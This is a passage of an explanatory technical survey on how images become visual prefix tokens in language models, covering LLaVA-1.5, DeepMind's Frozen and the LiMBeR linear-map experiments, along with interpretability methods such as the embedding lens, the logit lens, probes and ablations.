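# How visual prefix tokens are represented inside frozen language models

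## How an image becomes a sequence of vectors in a language model

A vision-language model takes an image and text and produces text, such as an answer to a question about a photograph. Many of these models contain a large language model first trained on text alone. A vision encoder (a network trained on images) and a small connecting network turn the image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). The system places this sequence before the user's text in the language model's input. Each vector is a *visual token*, and the sequence for one image is the *visual prefix*. The language model is *frozen* if training on images leaves its weights unchanged.

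A frozen language model can describe photographs even though its own training included none. Researchers trying to explain this have focused on three questions: whether visual tokens correspond to words, so that a prefix could be translated into something like "dog, sofa, lamp"; at which layers of the language model the content of the image reaches the text; and what changes when training also alters weights inside the language model. Published answers conflict, partly because the studies measure different things.

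### From pixels to visual tokens

LLaVA-1.5 is a convenient example because its parts are simple and public. It joins a vision encoder called CLIP to Vicuna, a chat model derived from Meta's LLaMA (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*). The second stage of training changes Vicuna's weights, so the language model is not frozen, but an image goes through the same steps as in systems that keep it frozen.

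Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a dog on a sofa and asks what animal it shows. The software makes the picture square and resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels. Papers differ on how it makes the picture square. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes padding the image, while *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes cropping it. The difference matters a little for an oblong photograph, because padding adds blank areas that still receive visual tokens, while cropping removes the edges.

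The encoder then cuts the square into patches. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed that a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, can process an image as a plain sequence of patches. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, with patches P pixels on a side, gives N = HW/P² of them. In LLaVA-1.5, P is 14:

N = (336 × 336) / 14² = 24 × 24 = 576

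A patch holds 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values each, or 588 numbers. A trained matrix maps these to a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the encoder adds a second trained vector that marks the patch's place in the image. The encoder's layers can then combine information from all the patches, so the output vector for the dog's ear may also carry information about the sofa or the whole scene. CLIP's developers trained this encoder jointly with a text encoder so that an image and its caption would receive similar vectors, which means that language has shaped the encoder's output before it reaches Vicuna.

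These vectors have the wrong length for Vicuna. A trained map, the *connector*, converts each of them to the length that the language model expects. (Papers also call it a projector or an adapter.) The first LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix:

H = W · Z

Here Z holds the encoder's output and H the visual tokens. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a two-layer MLP (multilayer perceptron), which is two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. This raised the score on GQA, a benchmark of questions about images, from 46.8 to 47.3. The single matrix had done nearly as well, but training also adjusted the language model in both versions, which could have made up for a weak connector.

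The connector processes each vector separately, turning 576 vectors into 576 visual tokens. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) reports that each token has 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-weight version of LLaVA-1.5, and *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports 5,120 for the larger version. In the smaller model, the prefix for one photograph contains about 2.4 million numbers, seven times the number of colour values in the resized image.

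Other systems use more or fewer tokens. InternVL3.5, which *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* compares with LLaVA, merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder outputs, which gives 256 tokens for a 448-pixel image. LLaVA-NeXT encodes several views of the same image and produces up to 2,880 tokens in the configuration used in *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026).

### Through the layers of the language model

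The question takes a shorter route. A tokenizer splits it into text tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each one the model looks up a row in its embedding matrix, a table with one vector for every entry in the vocabulary. These rows are the *input embeddings*. The system then strings everything together. In LLaVA-1.5, as *LLaVA-Mini* (2025) sets out, the system prompt comes first, then the image, then the user's words:

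[system prompt] [p₁ … p₅₇₆] [question]

Each text token enters the model as a row of the embedding table, but the connector can place a visual token anywhere in the same 4,096-dimensional space, possibly far from every row.

Vicuna's layers process all of these positions side by side. At each position there is a running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. It starts as the input vector, and every layer adds its output to it. In the notation of Neo and colleagues, the state at position i after layer l is

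hᵢˡ = hᵢˡ⁻¹ + aᵢˡ + fᵢˡ

where a is the output of the layer's attention and f the output of its MLP. Because layers add to the stream, whatever an early layer writes there stays available until a later one cancels it.

The MLP works on one position at a time. Attention is the only route between positions. Vicuna-7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads in each, according to *Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection* (2026), and every head moves information as follows:

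Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) V

The queries Q, keys K and values V are three linear transformations of the residual streams, and d is the number of entries in each key. The product QKᵀ scores how well each position's query matches each position's key. The softmax function turns the scores for one position into weights that add up to 1. The head then averages the values using these weights, applies one more linear transformation, and adds the result to the receiving position's residual stream.

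After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the final text position by its output matrix. This gives a score, or *logit*, for every entry in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next word. The model appends a word and repeats the process. It doesn't compute logits from the final states at the 576 visual positions, so information from the image can affect the answer only if attention carries it to the final text position, either directly or through earlier text positions.

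The term M in the attention formula is the *causal mask*. Its entry Mᵢⱼ is 0 when j ≤ i and −∞ when j > i. Softmax turns −∞ into a weight of zero, so no position receives information from later positions. Language models need this mask because they learn by predicting the next word and must not have access to that word when predicting it.

The visual tokens come before the question, so under this rule no layer can carry information from the question back to them. If the user asks about the animal in an image and then, in a new conversation, about the colour of the sofa in the same image, all 576 visual tokens go through identical states in all 32 layers. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) relies on this when it treats the states at visual positions as evidence about the image alone. The model can select what matters for a particular question only at the text positions.

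Visual tokens can draw on the question inside the language model only if it comes before them. When Liu and colleagues trained the original LLaVA, they randomly put either the image or the question first, so visual tokens could draw on the question in only some examples. The causal mask also restricts the visual tokens among themselves. Inside Vicuna, the first one, at the top left of the picture, receives nothing from the other 575, while the last can draw on all the others. This matters less than it might because the vision encoder has no such mask and has already mixed information across the patches.

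### What training requires of a visual token

Nothing so far makes a visual token resemble a word, and neither does the training objective. For an image with a caption, the loss that Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) give in *LatentLens* is

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | earlier text, image)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the caption only. The loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to each successive token of the caption. There is no term for the visual positions and no correct word for any of them.

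In the first training stage of the original LLaVA, Liu and colleagues minimised a loss of this form on 595,000 image-caption pairs, with both the vision encoder and Vicuna frozen. The training algorithm works backwards through the frozen language model to calculate how a small change in each visual token would alter the probability of the caption, then adjusts the connector to raise that probability. Frozen, a DeepMind system from 2021, trained its vision encoder in the same way. The loss measures only how well the model predicts the captions, so a connector could achieve the same loss with vectors that resemble no word embedding. Liu and colleagues' description of this stage as aligning image features with the language model's word embeddings is therefore an interpretation of the outcome.

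Research on text-only models had already shown that such vectors can work. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, froze the language model T5 and, for each task, trained a short sequence of input vectors, called a *soft prompt*, to place before the text. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, soft prompts for the largest T5 (11 billion weights) matched the results of retraining the whole model. The researchers also looked up the word embeddings nearest to the trained vectors. Vectors initialized from the names of answer categories typically still had those names as neighbours, but the prompts otherwise made no sense to a reader.

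Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, went further and produced soft prompts whose nearest words were misleading. They worked with GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks and added a second term to the loss:

loss = task loss + γ × distance from a chosen text

The 62 chosen texts were unrelated to the task; each was either the instruction for another task or a random sentence. The added term pulled the prompt towards the embeddings of the chosen text's words. On a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the words nearest to the resulting prompts overlapped 98% with the unrelated text, while accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%. Among the tasks, overlap was lowest, at 86%, for sorting questions by the type of answer they call for. It was lower still for very short prompts, staying below 60% with four vectors.

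GPT-2 has about 50,000 vocabulary entries in a space of more than a thousand dimensions, so the points whose nearest neighbour is a given word fill a large region. Two vectors with the same nearest word can affect the model very differently.

Khashabi and colleagues found these prompts by searching for them, so their result does not show that ordinary training produces misleading neighbours. Their soft prompts were also fixed for each task, whereas a connector computes new visual tokens for every image and may have less freedom to place them oddly. Even so, the result shows that we cannot safely infer what a vector does from the word nearest to it. The problem is also hard to train away. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, optimised prompts for GPT-2 to be both interpretable and effective, and found a trade-off between the two.

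### Two ways to read a vector as a word

Looking up words is still the usual first step because it takes little compute and needs no further training. There are two common ways to do it.

The *embedding lens* compares a vector h with the input embedding e of every word w in the vocabulary:

cos(h, e_w) = (h · e_w) / (‖h‖ ‖e_w‖)

A nearest-word search compares a vector h with each word's embedding e_w and returns the words with the highest cosine similarity. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Krojer and colleagues define the method this way, but Khashabi and colleagues used the dot product h · e_w, which favours words with long embeddings, so "nearest word" can mean different things in different papers.

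The *logit lens* applies the model's output matrix to a state from any layer, as if that state had come from the last one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write it as

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm[h] · W_U

where W_U is the output matrix and LayerNorm the rescaling that the model always carries out before it. In normal operation the remaining layers would first add their outputs to h. The logit lens sets all of those additions to zero, so it leaves out more the earlier the layer.

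The logit lens has known faults on text-only models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no sensible predictions from it before layer 21. They also found that, at most layers, its average output differed from the model's own average output by 4 to 5 bits. The corresponding gap between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model was 0.0068 bits. If the logit lens returns gibberish for a visual token in an early layer, the lens may therefore be at fault rather than the vector. Belrose and colleagues' own method, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer.

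The two lenses can disagree even when both work well. Elhage and colleagues point out that the output matrix is not the inverse of the embedding matrix, and that the direct path from one to the other helps predict the next word, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A toy model shows the effect. Its vocabulary is "fire", "truck" and "dog", its vectors have two numbers, and it omits the rescaling. A visual token has the state h = (0.9, 0.3).

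| Word | Input embedding | Cosine with h | Output vector | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fire | (1, 0) | 0.95 | (0, 1) | 0.3 |
| truck | (0, 1) | 0.32 | (2, 0) | 1.8 |
| dog | (−1, 0) | −0.95 | (−1, 0) | −0.9 |

The embedding lens returns "fire". The logit lens returns "truck", with a softmax probability of 78%, because "truck" tends to follow "fire" in this small language. Both readings are correct by their own definitions, but the logit lens reading is odder at a visual position because it predicts the next word where no word comes next.

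### Readable, text-like and used

If the rest of the toy model uses only the second number from this position, the 0.3, then setting the first number to zero doesn't change the model's answer, even though the embedding lens's output changes to "truck" and the logit lens's to "fire".

It helps to distinguish three claims about a vector. A vector is *readable* if an observer with a suitable tool can recover some fact about the image from it. It is *text-like* if it lies close to the model's text vectors. It is *used* if the model's output depends on it.

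The standard test of readability is a probe, a small classifier trained to recover some property, such as the colour of an object, from a model's internal states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that a probe may pick up something that merely correlates with the property, and that a powerful probe may fit noise. The lenses avoid fitting noise because they involve no training, but they return a word for any vector, even a random one. A word therefore counts as a reading only if it matches the picture more often than chance.

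Whether a vector is text-like depends on which text vectors it is compared with. These can be input embeddings or, as in Krojer and colleagues' *LatentLens*, the states of words in the middle of a sentence. A vector can also be readable without being text-like. Elhage and colleagues found that in large models the input embeddings and the output matrix mostly occupy a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the others free for different information. A probe could find the colour of the sofa in those other dimensions even while both lenses returned nonsense.

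Testing whether a model uses a piece of information requires an intervention. In an ablation, the researcher removes or replaces part of the input or of the model's activity and observes how the output changes. In attention knockout, the researcher sets the attention mask to −∞ between chosen positions in chosen layers, which stops information from passing directly between them, and checks whether the answer gets worse. The results of such interventions regularly contradict those of probes. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), a linear probe used a language model's states to identify where phrases began, with 85% accuracy. Removing that information improved the model's word prediction accuracy by 0.21 percentage points, whereas removing some other properties cut it to below 13%.

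*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects and found that probing and patching can disagree in both directions. Patching swaps a state from one run of the model into another. In the last layer, probes could recover the count from the tokens that covered the objects, but patching those tokens no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. Patching showed which tokens mattered, but not whether they carried the count itself or some intermediate signal.

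## How Frozen trained an image encoder through an unchanged language model

DeepMind researchers built Frozen to give a text-only language model access to images (Tsimpoukelli, Menick et al., *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, 2021). They left all of the model's weights unchanged to preserve its ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Everything the system learned about images had to reach the language model through two vectors.

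### Two visual tokens for each image

Frozen's language model has 7 billion weights, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers at each position, much like the Vicuna model in LLaVA-1.5. It was trained on C4, a public collection of web text. The vision encoder is NF-ResNet-50, a convolutional network that processes an image by sliding small trained filters across it. It started from random weights, unlike LLaVA's encoder, which had already been trained on captioned images.

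The software pads an image to a square and resizes it to 224 × 224 pixels. The encoder turns it into a grid of features, and a pooling step then combines the whole grid into one vector v(x). This vector has 2,048 numbers in the version that Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, rebuilt. A trained matrix W maps it to 8,192 numbers, which the system cuts into two visual tokens of 4,096 each:

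(i₁, i₂) = reshape(W · v(x))

Pooling removes the spatial grid, so neither of Frozen's two prefix tokens corresponds to a particular part of the image. LLaVA-1.5's prefix contains 288 times as many numbers as Frozen's.

The two tokens also largely duplicate each other. Both are linear functions of the same 2,048 numbers, and each has room for all of them, so one token could normally be calculated from the other. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues tried one, two and four tokens, and two worked best. The second token added no information about the image, so it probably helped by giving the language model two positions to work with.

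### Gradients through the frozen model

The training data were about three million image-caption pairs from a dataset called Conceptual Captions. Minimising the caption loss from the previous section amounts to maximising the log-likelihood, which for an image x with caption y₁ … y_L is

log p(y | x) = Σₗ log p(yₗ | i₁, i₂, t₁, …, tₗ₋₁)

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the input embeddings of the caption's tokens. Suppose the caption is "a dog on a sofa". After "a", a language model with no information about the image gives "dog" a low probability, because thousands of other words could follow. Training raises it by following a gradient for each visual token k:

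gₖ = Σₗ ∂ log p(yₗ | i₁, i₂, t₁, …, tₗ₋₁) / ∂iₖ

This list of 4,096 numbers gives the direction in which a small change to the token would raise the log-likelihood fastest. The algorithm works back through all 32 frozen layers to compute the list, then continues through the matrix W and into the encoder, and adjusts the weights of both.

The encoder learns only from how well the fixed language model predicts captions. It learns to distinguish dogs from sofas because doing so improves those predictions. If captions rarely mention some visual detail, such as the number of cushions on a sofa, training does little to make the encoder preserve it.

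Each training example had one image followed by its caption. Because the language model represents tokens' relative rather than absolute positions, the researchers could put images elsewhere in a prompt and use several at once. This let them show Frozen a few images with questions and answers before asking about a new image.

### From a constant prompt to one that depends on the image

Frozen extends a method called prefix tuning, a close relative of the soft prompts described earlier. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, trained one prefix for each task, such as turning tables of restaurant data into sentences, and used it for every table. In Frozen, a network computes a new prefix for each image:

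- prefix tuning: maximise Σ log p(y | P, x) over a constant P
- Frozen: maximise Σ log p(y | P(x)) over the weights of the network that computes P(x)

A constant prefix can steer the model towards a task, but it can't contain information about a particular input. Frozen's two tokens have to both make the model write a caption and carry information about the image.

Li and Liang's prefix also had more influence on the model than Frozen's, because they trained separate vectors for every layer. When they trained only the input vectors, their BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human-written text, fell on the restaurant task from 69.7 to 62.2 with ten vectors and to 48.1 with one. Frozen supplies vectors only at the input, like the soft prompts of Lester and colleagues. Lester and colleagues found that most sizes of T5 needed more than one such vector to do well, but the largest, with 11 billion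 weights, gave strong results with just one. This may help explain why two were enough for Frozen's 7-billion-weight model.

### Accuracy on questions about images

The main test was VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, made guessing harder by collecting, for most questions, a second, similar image with a different answer. Answering "yes" to every question still scores 24.0% on the validation set, and a model trained on the dataset's questions and answers without the images scores 43.0%.

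Frozen had been trained only on captions and had to generate its answers as free text. The examples in the table are images with questions and answers placed in the prompt.

| System | No examples | One example | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.5% | 35.7% | 38.2% |
| Language model fine-tuned as well | 24.0% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Trained on blacked-out images | 26.2% | 33.5% | 33.3% |
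| Whole system trained from scratch | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These scores were low even in 2021, when Oscar reached 73.8% after training on VQAv2, but they can be reproduced. *MAGMA* (Eichenberg, Black and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt Frozen around GPT-J, a public language model with 6 billion weights. This copy, without the small trained modules that MAGMA later adds, scored 28.6% with no examples and 38.1% with four.

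The system trained from scratch saw only captions and never produced a correct answer, so Frozen's ability to answer questions came from the language model's earlier training on text. Fine-tuning on captions seems to have damaged that ability, since zero-shot accuracy fell to what always answering "yes" would score. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of caption data compared with the text in the original training. The change in the language model could account for the whole drop, so the result doesn't show that the fine-tuned system had worse visual tokens.

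### What the blacked-out control rules out

For the control, the researchers trained the same system but made every image black. The encoder then computes the same two vectors every time, so training can only find the best constant prefix, as in prefix tuning. The control has the same language model as Frozen and the same text in its prompt. It can still use the wording of a question, the answer format in the examples and any general benefit of a trained prefix, so Frozen's advantage over it must come from the images, apart from chance differences between training runs.

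That advantage is 3.3 percentage points with no examples, 2.2 with one and 4.9 with four. Luck in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it, since the validation set has about 214,000 of them, but the researchers report only one figure for each system, so the variation between runs is unknown. Most of the benefit of the examples also came from their text, since four examples raised Frozen's accuracy by 8.7 points and the control's by 7.1.

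The two vectors can convey more of what the questions ask about if training rewards it. When VQAv2's own training questions were added to the training data, Frozen reached 48.4% and its blacked-out counterpart 39.1%, a gap of 9.3 points.

Merullo and colleagues built their own version of Frozen, also around GPT-J, to compare with a system in which they trained only a linear map. With no examples, GPT-J scored 20.6% on VQAv2 without any image input, 25.3% with a prefix from a random, untrained encoder, and 27.2% with a prefix from the trained one. Most of the improvement thus appeared even when the prefix had little useful visual content. The trained encoder had a much larger advantage in captioning. On the NoCaps images, it scored 27.3 on CIDEr, a measure that rewards words specific to the picture, while the random encoder scored 5.0. VQAv2 accuracy without training on the task is therefore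 a poor measure of how much visual information a prefix contains.

### Knowledge from the language model

Tsimpoukelli and colleagues tested Frozen and a version with a smaller language model of 400 million weights on OKVQA, a set of questions about pictures that require outside knowledge. Frozen scored 5.9% with no examples and 12.6% with four, while the smaller version scored 4.0% and 6.6%. The blacked-out control scored 3.3% with no examples.

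The researchers take the difference as evidence that Frozen draws on facts stored in the language model. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate that effect from two other possible causes. A larger model may also be better at learning from examples, and each system had its own encoder, trained through its own language model.

In a more direct demonstration, Frozen was given a picture of an airplane and asked who invented it, and it named the Wright brothers. It could not have learned this from its training captions, because Conceptual Captions replaces names with general words such as "person". Frozen first needed two examples that named the inventors of the microscope and the Model T car, and the researchers chose the answer from about five attempts.

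### What the scores imply about the two vectors

The airplane example suggests that visual tokens can activate some of the same knowledge as the word "airplane", even though the question didn't contain that word. The researchers also tested Frozen with invented words. They showed it pictures from two categories, labelled "dax" and "blicket", and asked it to name a new picture. With five pictures of each category, it was right 58.9% of the time, compared with 45.3% when they hid the images at test time and 50% for guessing at random. To do this, the model needs the tokens for pictures of the same kind of thing, such as dogs, to have something in common, but they don't have to resemble the word "dog". The effect was weak, and with five categories Frozen did little better than chance.

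In the terms of the previous section, these results show that the model uses its visual tokens. They don't show whether the tokens are text-like. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues describe the encoder as mapping images into the language model's word embedding space, but this requires only that the vectors have the right length. They did not look up the words nearest to them. At least three arrangements would fit the scores:

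- A visual token for a dog lies close to the input embedding of "dog".
- It lies far from every word, and the early layers convert it into something like the state that "dog" would produce.
- It never resembles a text vector at any layer, but still makes "dog" more likely at the text positions.

We can't use good performance to decide between these. Khashabi and colleagues trained some soft prompts to lie near unrelated text and others to lie near a correct description of the task. Both kinds were about 1.5% less accurate than unrestricted prompts, so being near the correct description didn't help. Most of these prompts were longer than Frozen's two vectors, so the result may not fully apply to Frozen.

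The scores don't measure how detailed the prefix's content is either. *Few-Shot VQA with Frozen LLMs* (2024) compared visual tokens with written captions as input to a frozen Flan-T5 XL model and found that the tokens did not necessarily give better answers. A prefix with no more content than a short caption could therefore do quite well on visual questions.

*ClipCap* (Mokady, Hertz and Bermano, 2021), a similar system from the same year, does offer some evidence about nearest words. The researchers connected CLIP to GPT-2 and applied the embedding lens to each visual token. When they trained GPT-2 along with the connector, the nearest entries included words that fitted the image, such as "motorcycle". When they froze GPT-2, the result was "essentially unreadable", and much of the prefix was the same for different images. They suggest that a connector for a frozen model must also steer it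 towards writing captions, which would explain the shared part. The unreadable prefixes still worked well on COCO, a standard captioning benchmark, where the frozen version scored 113.1 on CIDEr and the fine-tuned one 108.4. On Conceptual Captions, the frozen version scored 71.8 and the fine-tuned one 87.3.

This makes it doubtful that Frozen's two vectors would have been readable as words, but the evidence is limited. Mokady and colleagues illustrated their finding with a handful of images and reported no count of matching words. They also used different connectors, a transformer for the frozen GPT-2 and an MLP for the fine-tuned one, so freezing may not be the only cause of the difference in readability.

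## How LiMBeR joined two frozen models with one linear map

Frozen showed that an image encoder trained through a language model can learn to work with it. It did not test whether an image encoder trained separately would already be compatible with a language model. Merullo and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training a single matrix to connect a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model, leaving both models unchanged. They named the method LiMBeR, for "Linearly Mapping Between Representation spaces".

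### The linear-map hypothesis

Merullo and colleagues hypothesized that language models and image models arrange their concepts similarly enough for a linear map to carry one arrangement into the other. For example, a language model can learn from text alone that dogs resemble wolves more than sofas, and an image model can learn much the same from photographs. In an early abstract, they called the concepts "functionally equivalent (up to a linear transformation)". In the published version, they make the weaker claim that the concepts are structurally similar.

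As in the first LLaVA, the connector is a single matrix W, which turns an encoder output z into W · z. W can rotate, stretch or flatten the encoder's space, but it can't bend it. Suppose an encoder used one number for stripes and another for a horse-like shape. The matrix could add them, so that a zebra scored 2 while a striped shirt and a brown horse each scored 1. It could not give the zebra a high score while scoring the shirt, the horse and a blank wall all at 0. That takes a nonlinear step, which has to happen in the encoder or the language model, and LiMBeR freezes both. In Frozen, the encoder could learn whatever nonlinear steps the language model needed, so we can infer little from its results about what image models learn by themselves.

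### Three encoders and their controls

The language model was GPT-J. The three encoders differed in how much language had shaped their training:

- BEIT learned to predict hidden parts of images and never received a label or a caption. It produces 196 visual tokens, one for each patch in a 14 × 14 grid.
- NF-ResNet-50, the type of encoder used in Frozen, learned to sort images into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. It produces two visual tokens from one pooled vector.
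- CLIP learned to match images with captions. The version used here is a convolutional network whose 12 × 12 grid of features gives 144 visual tokens.

ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning, so NF-ResNet-50 was indirectly exposed to language when it was trained to predict these classes. BEIT is therefore the only encoder that provides a clean test of whether a linear map can connect an image-only model to a text-only one.

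The matrix has about 4 million weights for BEIT, 13 million for CLIP and 17 million for NF-ResNet-50, each less than 0.3% of GPT-J's weight count. Merullo and colleagues trained each matrix for 15,000 steps on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), using the same dataset and kind of caption loss as Frozen.

The researchers also tested several controls. Two used encoders with random weights. A third, the "tuned" version, trained NF-ResNet-50 along with the linear map, as a stand-in for Frozen. A fourth used a BEIT further trained to classify images. Finally, they trained their own copy of MAGMA, which uses the same CLIP encoder and GPT-J but also trains the encoder and small modules inside the language model.

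### Captions and answers

The captioning scores below are CIDEr scores on NoCaps and COCO. The question-answering scores are accuracies on VQAv2 with zero or four examples in the prompt.

| System | Visual tokens | NoCaps | COCO | VQAv2, none | VQAv2, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 144 | 43.9 | 54.9 | 33.3% | 40.3% |
| BEIT, trained to classify | 196 | 45.3 | 51.0 | – | – |
| NF-ResNet-50 | 2 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 27.6% | 39.2% |
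| BEIT | 196 | 18.9 | 22.3 | 24.9% | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet-50, random | 2 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 25.3% | 37.4% |
| NF-ResNet-50, tuned | 2 | 27.3 | 35.3 | 27.2% | 39.2% |
| MAGMA, retrained | 144 | 38.7 | 47.5 | 24.6% | 41.5% |
| GPT-J without the image | 0 | – | – | 20.6% | 37.0% |

Training NF-ResNet-50 through GPT-J brought no benefit over leaving it frozen. LiMBeR with CLIP beat MAGMA at captioning and, by a large margin, at question answering without examples, but with four examples MAGMA answered questions better by 1.2 points.

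MAGMA's developers had reported higher accuracies for their own version, 32.7% without examples and 43.8% with four. According to Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried (2023), in *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs*, that version had much more training data, which comprised 25 million image-text pairs and included VQAv2's training set. In Merullo and colleagues' NoCaps test, however, the released MAGMA scored 16.9, less than half the score of their retrained copy. Changing MAGMA's training data thus affected its result more than switching between MAGMA and LiMBeR did. On these benchmarks, with three million captions for training, training more than the matrix did not reliably help.

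Koh and colleagues' system suggests one reason. It also connects a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen language model, OPT, through a linear map. When they fine-tuned a small OPT as well, the caption loss fell on both the training and the validation data. But the system's accuracy at choosing the right reply from 100 candidates in a dialogue about an image dropped from 14.6% to 1.0%, the same as guessing. Fine-tuning on captions had also lowered Frozen's accuracy on VQAv2.

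### What the encoder's training contributes

The captioning scores of the three original encoders rise with the amount of language in their training. The encoders also differ in architecture, training images and number of visual tokens, so this pattern alone proves little. The two versions of BEIT are easier to compare because they share an architecture and both produce 196 tokens. Training BEIT further to classify its pretraining images raised its NoCaps score from 18.9 to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's.

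Merullo and colleagues conclude that language supervision is the deciding factor. Class labels were evidently enough, since the BEIT trained to classify images had seen no captions before LiMBeR's training began. But the labels may have helped for a reason largely unrelated to language. An image classifier normally ends in a linear layer, so training it favors outputs from which a linear map can recover the class. The original BEIT might separate elephants from hippos in a nonlinear form that LiMBeR's linear map can't extract, and the experiment doesn't distinguish this from a BEIT that fails to separate them at all.

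Even the original BEIT conveyed some information about the images, scoring about four times as high on NoCaps as a randomly initialised BEIT. It did relatively better on CLIPScore, which gives credit for captions with the right meaning but different words. There it closed 80% of the gap between the random and the pretrained NF-ResNet-50, compared with 59% on CIDEr.

NoCaps also separates images of objects that are common in COCO from images of other objects. On the common objects, BEIT scored 20.3, close to NF-ResNet-50's 21.3. On the others, BEIT fell to 16.3, while NF-ResNet-50 rose to 31.2. BEIT therefore did worse mainly on images where a good caption needed a less common name.

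BEIT's visual tokens did not help on VQAv2. With no examples, BEIT scored slightly below the random NF-ResNet-50, and with four examples it scored 5.3 points below GPT-J without the image. The questions usually have short answers, so an almost correct word gets no credit. In examples that Merullo and colleagues selected, GPT-J with BEIT's prefix called a tennis racket a baseball bat and a giraffe a peacock.

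### Properties without names

Merullo and colleagues studied such mistakes with pictures of animals. GPT-J named the right animal in 59% of cases with CLIP, but in only 13% with BEIT.

They then asked how wrong the answers were. One measure was how close the animal named was to the correct one in a taxonomy, on a scale where 1 means the same animal. BEIT's mistakes averaged 0.80, only slightly closer than the 0.76 for an animal picked at random.

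The results for properties, such as an animal's size, were much better. If GPT-J calls an elephant a hippo, it still gets the size right. Precision, the share of conveyed properties that were correct, was between 0.89 and 0.98 for all three encoders. Merullo and colleagues take this to mean that BEIT transfers visual properties about as well as the other encoders and falls behind only on categories.

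The contrast with 13% makes BEIT look better than it should, because properties are easier to get right than names. Many animals are large, and most of those in photographs have four legs and a tail, so a wrong animal still shares many properties with the right one. The finding is more convincing as a comparison between encoders, where BEIT was far behind CLIP on names but quite close on properties.

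### The number of tokens and the language model's guesses

Merullo and colleagues did not control for the number of visual tokens, because they had limited computing resources. They argue that the number should make little difference, since Tsimpoukelli and colleagues tried several for Frozen and found only small effects.

That reply is weak for two reasons. First, the Frozen experiments used at most four tokens, all from the same pooled vector, while LiMBeR's 196 or 144 tokens come from different parts of the image and can carry details that pooling removes. Second, NF-ResNet-50 scored 28.5 on NoCaps with 2 tokens and the classifying BEIT scored 45.3 with 196, although both had learned from class labels. The number of tokens could explain some of that gap, but BEIT is also a larger network and learned from a larger set of images.

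Long prefixes may also reduce accuracy, which could partly explain BEIT's poor result with four examples. A four-example VQAv2 prompt contains five images, or 980 visual tokens for BEIT, 720 for CLIP and 10 for NF-ResNet-50. Going from two examples to four lowered BEIT's accuracy by 3.0 points and CLIP's by 0.5, but raised NF-ResNet-50's by 0.6. MAGMA uses as many tokens as CLIP and still improved, perhaps because its trained modules help GPT-J handle them.

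A small number of tokens can support reasonable answers. Koh and colleagues' system uses one visual token per image and reached 28.5% on VQAv2 without examples, compared with 33.3% for LiMBeR with CLIP. The two systems use different language models and versions of CLIP, so the gap may not come from the token count. Differences in testing can also change scores by a similar amount. When Koh and colleagues ran the released MAGMA, they got 28.4%, while its developers had reported 32.7%.

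Another problem is what Merullo and colleagues call "LM runoff". If GPT-J recognises a beach, it may add that someone is building a sandcastle, because the two often occur together in text. If the photograph does contain a sandcastle, the prefix will seem to have conveyed it. The researchers say that the problem is limited in scope and that their results show some transfer of image information across several large datasets. They also tested GPT-J on VQAv2 without images.

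This shows that some information passes from the image to the text, but not how much. The random encoders don't help measure the amount, because they rarely give GPT-J a correct first word from which to guess the rest. A better control would give GPT-J the word "beach" in text, without the image, and count how many of the remaining details it could supply. Until someone does this, a detailed LiMBeR caption is only weak evidence that the visual tokens are detailed.

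### Whether a working map shows similar structure

LiMBeR is an example of *model stitching*, in which researchers join part of one network to part of another through a simple trained layer. Merullo and colleagues infer from its success that the two models have similar conceptual structures, but research on stitching gives reasons to doubt this inference.

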